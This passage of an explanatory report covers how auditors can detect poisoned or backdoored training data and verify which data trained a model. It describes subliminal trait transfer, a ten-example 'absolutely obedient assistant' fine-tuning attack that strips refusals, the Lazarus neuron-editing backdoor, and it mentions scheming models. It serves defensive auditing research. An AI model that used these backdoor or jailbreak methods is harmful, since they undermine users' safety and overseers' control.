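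Reading the data by eye and running the usual content filters therefore don't catch subliminal learning, but other kinds of inspection can still help. A provenance record can show which model wrote the data and whether it shares a base with the model in training. The auditor can then test the teacher directly. This is relevant to policy data because companies routinely train new models on the output of earlier ones. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations should examine where models and data came from as well as behaviour. However, if the teacher's fault is hidden behind a trigger, the record only identifies which model to investigate.

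Rewriting the data does not reliably prevent subliminal learning. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models still acquired the trait in many cases after the researchers paraphrased the prompts in the dataset.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, developed a way to find an unknown trait by training on the data instead of reading them. They have one teacher produce several datasets on different tasks, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on each. The skills that the copies learn differ from task to task, while the teacher's trait changes all of them in much the same way. The method looks for the most consistent change:

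estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ · (average parameter change)

S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. With two unrelated directions, applying S⁻¹ divides the average change in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose four datasets change the model by 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9 in the trait's direction and by 2, 2, 10 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The average change is six times larger for the skill, but after the division the trait scores 100 and the skill scores about 0.4.

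Egan and colleagues then exaggerated the change they had found, and the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects. They tested only animal preferences, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues also cite two other 2026 studies on finding subliminal signals in datasets, including one with a method that picks out the affected part of a mostly clean dataset. An auditor may therefore be able to use a model to find a signal that people can't see by reading the data.

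Egler and colleagues' auditor struggled more with subliminal data than with any other attack. When it did flag the bad model, this was often because it mistook the instruction to reply only with numbers for a jailbreak and tested the model with similar wording.

### Harmless data that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless and contain nothing hidden. Egler and colleagues cite 2023 research by Xiangyu Qi and others, who found that training on the Alpaca instruction dataset can interfere with a model's safeguards. Training on Alpaca also did this in Hsiung and colleagues' experiment. One of Egler and colleagues' own benign models, trained on Kashmiri text, occasionally answered harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent.

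Reading the data can't find the fault here because no individual example is faulty. Comparing datasets can give some warning, as it did for Hsiung and colleagues' two models, but the most direct check is to fine-tune the model and repeat the safety tests. No trigger is involved, so ordinary harmful requests should reveal the damage. This case supports judging the model by its behaviour alone.

An attacker can also deliberately use harmless content. In one attack from the 2023 research, ten examples give the model a new identity as an absolutely obedient assistant and show it carrying out innocent tasks. After fine-tuning on these examples, the model also obeys harmful requests. Each example passes a content filter, but a person who read all ten would probably find the repeated identity suspicious. Egler and colleagues' auditor recognised the attack from the data.

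### A backdoor that was never in the data

Microsoft's Lazarus technique puts a backdoor in a model without poisoning its training data or retraining it. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited fewer than ten neurons (individual computing units) in a finished model. An edited AI agent with 8 billion parameters produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of cases with the trigger and in none of the evaluated cases without it. On a 27-billion-parameter model, the attack worked 51% to 84% of the time.

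Data inspection cannot detect this at all. The datasets and their fingerprints are unchanged, and data attribution has no responsible training example to find. Even a perfect data audit would give the same result for the original and the edited model. The attack requires access to the stored parameters, which an insider or someone with a stolen account might have. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft has not seen anyone use it in a real attack.

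Inspecting the parameters works better. A detector that an AI agent built flagged 91.4% of the edited models without access to the originals, but it also wrongly flagged 9.7% of the unedited models. If one in 1,000 models on a large hosting website had been edited, fewer than 1% of the detector's flags would be correct.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing the model's parameters with the originals. Legitimate fine-tuning changes many parameters slightly, while an edit of this kind changes a few by a large amount. The relevant provenance record is therefore that of the model itself, from the end of training to release.

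In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, complained that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection or false-positive rates. Zeng and colleagues report both in their paper. Kirkwood also objected that catching the researchers' own edits doesn't show that the detector would catch an edit an attacker designed to avoid it, and that objection still applies.

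## Who can see the data, and how its use can be proved

Reading samples, running classifiers and tracing a bad answer to its source all require the dataset, and most people who want to judge a model never get it. Their access depends on their relationship with the developer and on whether the data are open.

| Who is looking | Open dataset | Closed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | All of it, and how they used it | Usually all of it, except what contractors keep to themselves |
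| Customer | All of it | Documentation and any promises in the contract |
| Contracted auditor | All of it | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Public | All of it | A general summary, if anything |

Outsiders were able to audit Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset because it was open. But an outsider who downloads an open dataset doesn't know which version a company trained on, what it removed or what private data it added.

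Developers can also be unaware of how their own training data was made. The Tom's Guide article *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly from the data-labelling firm Surge AI, that listed more than 120 websites workers could use when writing fine-tuning data for Claude and more than 50 they could not. Anthropic said it had not known about the list, which became public only because someone had left it in an open online folder.

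Contracted auditors have mostly worked with models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 before release was between two and three weeks. The deepest technical access was to versions without safety filters or without training to refuse harmful requests. Such access helps an evaluator find out what a model can do, but not who wrote its preference labels.

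### Whether access to the model is enough

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more. White-box access, to the model's parameters and internal calculations, allows stronger attacks and lets auditors train the model further. What the paper calls "outside-the-box" access, to information about development, including the data, helps auditors examine how a company built the model and design better-targeted tests.

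*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also from 2024, defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit because it works on any kind of model, shows how the system really behaves, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access.

The two papers are therefore compatible. An auditor can't tell from the data alone how the model behaves, but may not know what to test if they see only its outputs. Egler and colleagues' AI auditor did best when it used the data to design its tests.

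*We need 3rd party training run assessments* proposes that outsiders inspect post-training runs for signs that a model is learning to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative. Outside specialists could apply what they learn at one company to the next, but only if several companies allow inspections. The main obstacle is that the inspectors would need access to very sensitive material.

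### Objections to showing the data

Companies object most often that their data are trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI, in its lawsuit against the state's disclosure law, said training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Whitmer and Rashkovich reply in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) that the law requires only a general description, like the ingredients on a food label. Such a description addresses xAI's complaint about publication better than it meets an auditor's needs, because it can't show whether a preferred answer in the training data reveals a PIN.

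An auditor who needs the examples can promise confidentiality instead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Confidentiality limits leaks but doesn't settle what the auditor may publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The company and the auditor then argue over redactions.

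Personal data raise a different problem, because policy data can include conversations with users. A developer can remove names and addresses before an audit. This protects people, but it would make a poisoned example harder to find if its trigger is a person's name. The developer could instead replace each name with its own invented name throughout the data, which would preserve the pattern.

Safety datasets also contain dangerous or illegal material, such as requests for information about weapons and sometimes the answers. A company has good reason not to give this material to every customer, but specialists can review it under controlled conditions. Harmful content is also a reason to inspect a dataset. Whitmer and Rashkovich point out that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset, and that the public knows about it only because outsiders could examine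 the data.

The objection most specific to security is that an attacker who reads the data will learn what the model was not trained to resist. Hsiung and colleagues gave a similar reason for keeping safety data private. But Nasr and colleagues' search usually broke the MELON defence even without information about how the defence worked, so a developer can't rely on secrecy to stop attackers from exploiting a gap. Confidential review lets an auditor find the gap without making it public.

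### Questioning a dataset without reading it

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tested a way to meet several of these objections. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted a non-public dataset of more than 200,000 documents. The dataset combined parts of two public collections, Falcon-RefinedWeb and OpenOrca, with a private set from UK AISI that contained a lot of information about particular biological agents. An outside evaluator had to find out whether it mentioned three of these agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The team chose relatively benign agents to stand in for more dangerous ones.

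The evaluator first received mock data with the same structure as the real data but invented contents. They wrote a search program, checked that it ran correctly on the mock data, and submitted it through OpenMined's PySyft software. The developer could read the code and either request changes or approve it. The approved program then ran on the real data on EleutherAI's side. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary, and the evaluator never saw the documents.

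The search used a standard method called TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is rare in the collection. In one common form,

weight of a word in a document = (times it appears there) × log(N / number of documents that contain it)

where N is the total number of documents. A word that appears in all 200,000 gets a weight of zero. One that appears in only 20 gets about 9.2 each time it occurs. The table shows precision, the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

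| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

Nearly nine in ten of the documents the search returned for RSV were irrelevant, and it missed four in ten of the relevant ones. Searching by meaning might do better. EleutherAI stresses that it was demonstrating the method of access. The searches were good enough for the evaluator, who wanted only a yes or no for each agent.

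Policy data would be harder to audit this way. The evaluator knew the names of the three agents, but someone looking for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. Mock data won't reveal the trigger either, because whoever invents the data has no reason to include it. To work out an attacker's code, as Egler and colleagues' auditor did, a remote evaluator would need the developer to release some examples. EleutherAI suggests this as an option for checking results.

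The developer also sees the evaluator's program. If it contains private test questions to search for in the training data, the developer learns those questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as model owners do, and explores cryptographic and hardware methods that might protect both.

In EleutherAI and OpenMined's project, the evaluator had no independent proof that the program had run as submitted or on the promised dataset, so a dishonest company could run it on a cleaned copy of the data. They left this problem for future work.

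### What a fingerprint proves

An auditor who reads a clean dataset still has to establish that the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. As a first step, the developer can publish a fingerprint of the dataset before training, so that the auditor can tell if the developer later presents a different file. The fingerprint of a large dataset reveals almost nothing about its contents, so the developer can publish it without exposing its secrets.

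The developer can also fingerprint every example separately and combine the fingerprints into one value that it publishes. The auditor then picks examples at random. The developer reveals only those examples and proves that each was in the original file.

Seeing a dataset does not show how it was used in training. A signed record can link the dataset's fingerprint to a particular training run and to the fingerprint of the finished parameters, so that later changes to the files can be detected. But if the developer's own software writes the record, a dishonest developer can put anything in it, and the signature shows only who made the claim. Secure hardware can sign a record of which program it ran on which files, though the auditor must then trust the chip's maker and know that no training happened elsewhere.

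*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers typically made general claims about their data that nobody could verify, especially for fine-tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning, the stages that use policy data. The paper also mentioned cryptographic proofs that would confirm which data someone used in training, but said research on them was just beginning.

### Repeating part of the training

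Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of parameters. Their work builds on an earlier idea, proof of learning, in which the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, explains how a verifier could use them. Each record contains W_i, the parameters at step i, along with the list of data used to reach them and other details needed to continue training. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next:

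accept the segment if ‖W′_{i+1} − W_{i+1}‖ ≤ ε

W′ is the verifier's result, W is the developer's, and ε is the largest difference the verifier will tolerate. The verifier needs this tolerance because different chips can round the same calculation slightly differently, but it will therefore miss an undeclared example that moves the parameters by less than ε. The smallest detectable change depends on how exactly the verifier can reproduce the original run, so no single number of poisoned examples applies to every model.

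Checking every segment means repeating the whole training run, so a verifier would normally check a random selection. If the verifier repeats a share q of the segments and the developer hid data in s of them, the chance of repeating at least one affected segment is about

1 − (1 − q)^s

A random check of 5% of the training segments has about an 88% chance of including a poisoned one if the developer spread 42 poisoned examples over 42 segments, but only a 5% chance if all 42 are in one segment. A dishonest developer who expected spot checks would therefore put them all in one segment.

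A verifier may be able to afford to repeat all of the training on policy data, since small-scale preference training like that in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* costs only a few dollars in computing. Repeating a large reinforcement learning run would cost far more, and the verifier would also need a log of the answers the model wrote during training.

Choi and colleagues add a way for the developer to commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples. Otherwise a developer might try many seeds and keep the one that gave the effect it wanted. They also use the fact that a model briefly fits recently seen examples unusually well. In simplified form, the verifier measures how far the loss on an example z fell during the segment in which the developer claims to have used it:

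drop(z) = L(z; W_i) − L(z; W_{i+1})

If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.6 on the claimed examples, but only from 2.0 to 1.9 on similar examples that the model has not seen, the larger drop is evidence that the developer used the claimed data. If both fell by 0.1, the developer may have left the claimed data out. This test takes little compute and can catch a company that shows an auditor 5,000 good safety examples it never used. It is less useful for finding secret additions, because the verifier can measure the loss only on examples it has.

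In experiments, these procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack from proof-of-learning research. An attacker who designs a new attack to evade the checks might do better, as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers did against published jailbreak defences.

A more recent test, from *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, needs only the model's output and the dataset, not checkpoints. It too can support a claim that the developer used a dataset, but it can't show that the developer used nothing else.

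Even a perfect proof of which data a model was trained on would not show whether that data was safe. If a contractor delivered poisoned labels, the proof would confirm only that the model was trained on them. The verifier also has to know where the base model came from, and that the deployed model has the same parameters as the final model in the training record. Anyone can check the parameters of an open-weight model by computing a fingerprint, but customers of a closed service can't, because they never receive them.

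### What developers disclose now

By one measure, AI developers have become less transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The average in 2023 was 37, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The 2023 edition scored 10 companies and the 2024 edition scored 14, so the averages are not strictly comparable. The 2025 edition found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but it identified weak reporting of overlap between training and test data as a problem. Assessors need to know about this overlap to interpret a test score.

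The overall scores in Stanford CRFM's transparency reports cover much more than data, so the individual answers are more informative. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI one point for explaining its web crawler but none for its five largest sources of public datasets, which it did not disclose. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a description of Claude 4's training data, which came partly from labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. An auditor learns from this that contractors and users contributed, which matters for poisoning, but not which examples they supplied.

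Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data before offering a generative AI system to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether the developer cleaned them, and whether they contain personal information (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Fine-tuning that materially changes a system also triggers the duty, so post-training is within the law's scope. But developers don't have to list individual items, and OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, and users and human trainers.

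xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, and xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remains in force. Their ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, with the constitutional claims still to come.

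The outcome of the case between xAI and California will make little difference to a security assessment. If California wins, assessors will get a summary that is too general to show mislabelled or poisoned examples. Companies can still agree to show auditors their data if xAI wins.

### Whether embedded evaluators will see the data

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports that the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers adequate access to include information about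 how it trained its models.

METR can therefore probably see much of the policy data, although neither report mentions training data by name. But if the exclusion of customer data covers conversations that users agreed to share for training, METR can't read the part of the data that a malicious customer could most easily poison.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that assessors receive some of the resources its researchers use, including "training and evaluation data", depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the terms of each agreement.

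| Assessor | Data in the announced terms | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Relevant training data and records of training interventions | Did training encourage models to work against their developers? |
| METR | Samples of what the model did in one large reinforcement learning run | What misbehaviour did existing tests and monitors miss? |
| Transluce | Supporting data on model behaviour | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training? |
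| Goodfire | None specified | What do the model's internal workings show during training? |

None of the four assignments is a general check of whether OpenAI's policy data are accurate, complete and free of tampering. Apollo's work comes closest to a data audit, but it concerns a model's hidden aims.

The companies also keep considerable control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that assessors can't read internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards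 exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Confidential access also means everyone else has to rely on the assessor's word. In November, METR published a separate, heavily redacted report on how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a statement that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Under the October agreement, METR can at least say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

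Embedded assessors may be better able than other outsiders to check which data a company used. OpenAI's list of resources includes training data, checkpoints and source code, which are most of what a verifier needs to repeat part of a training run. The announced assignments don't mention repeating any training.
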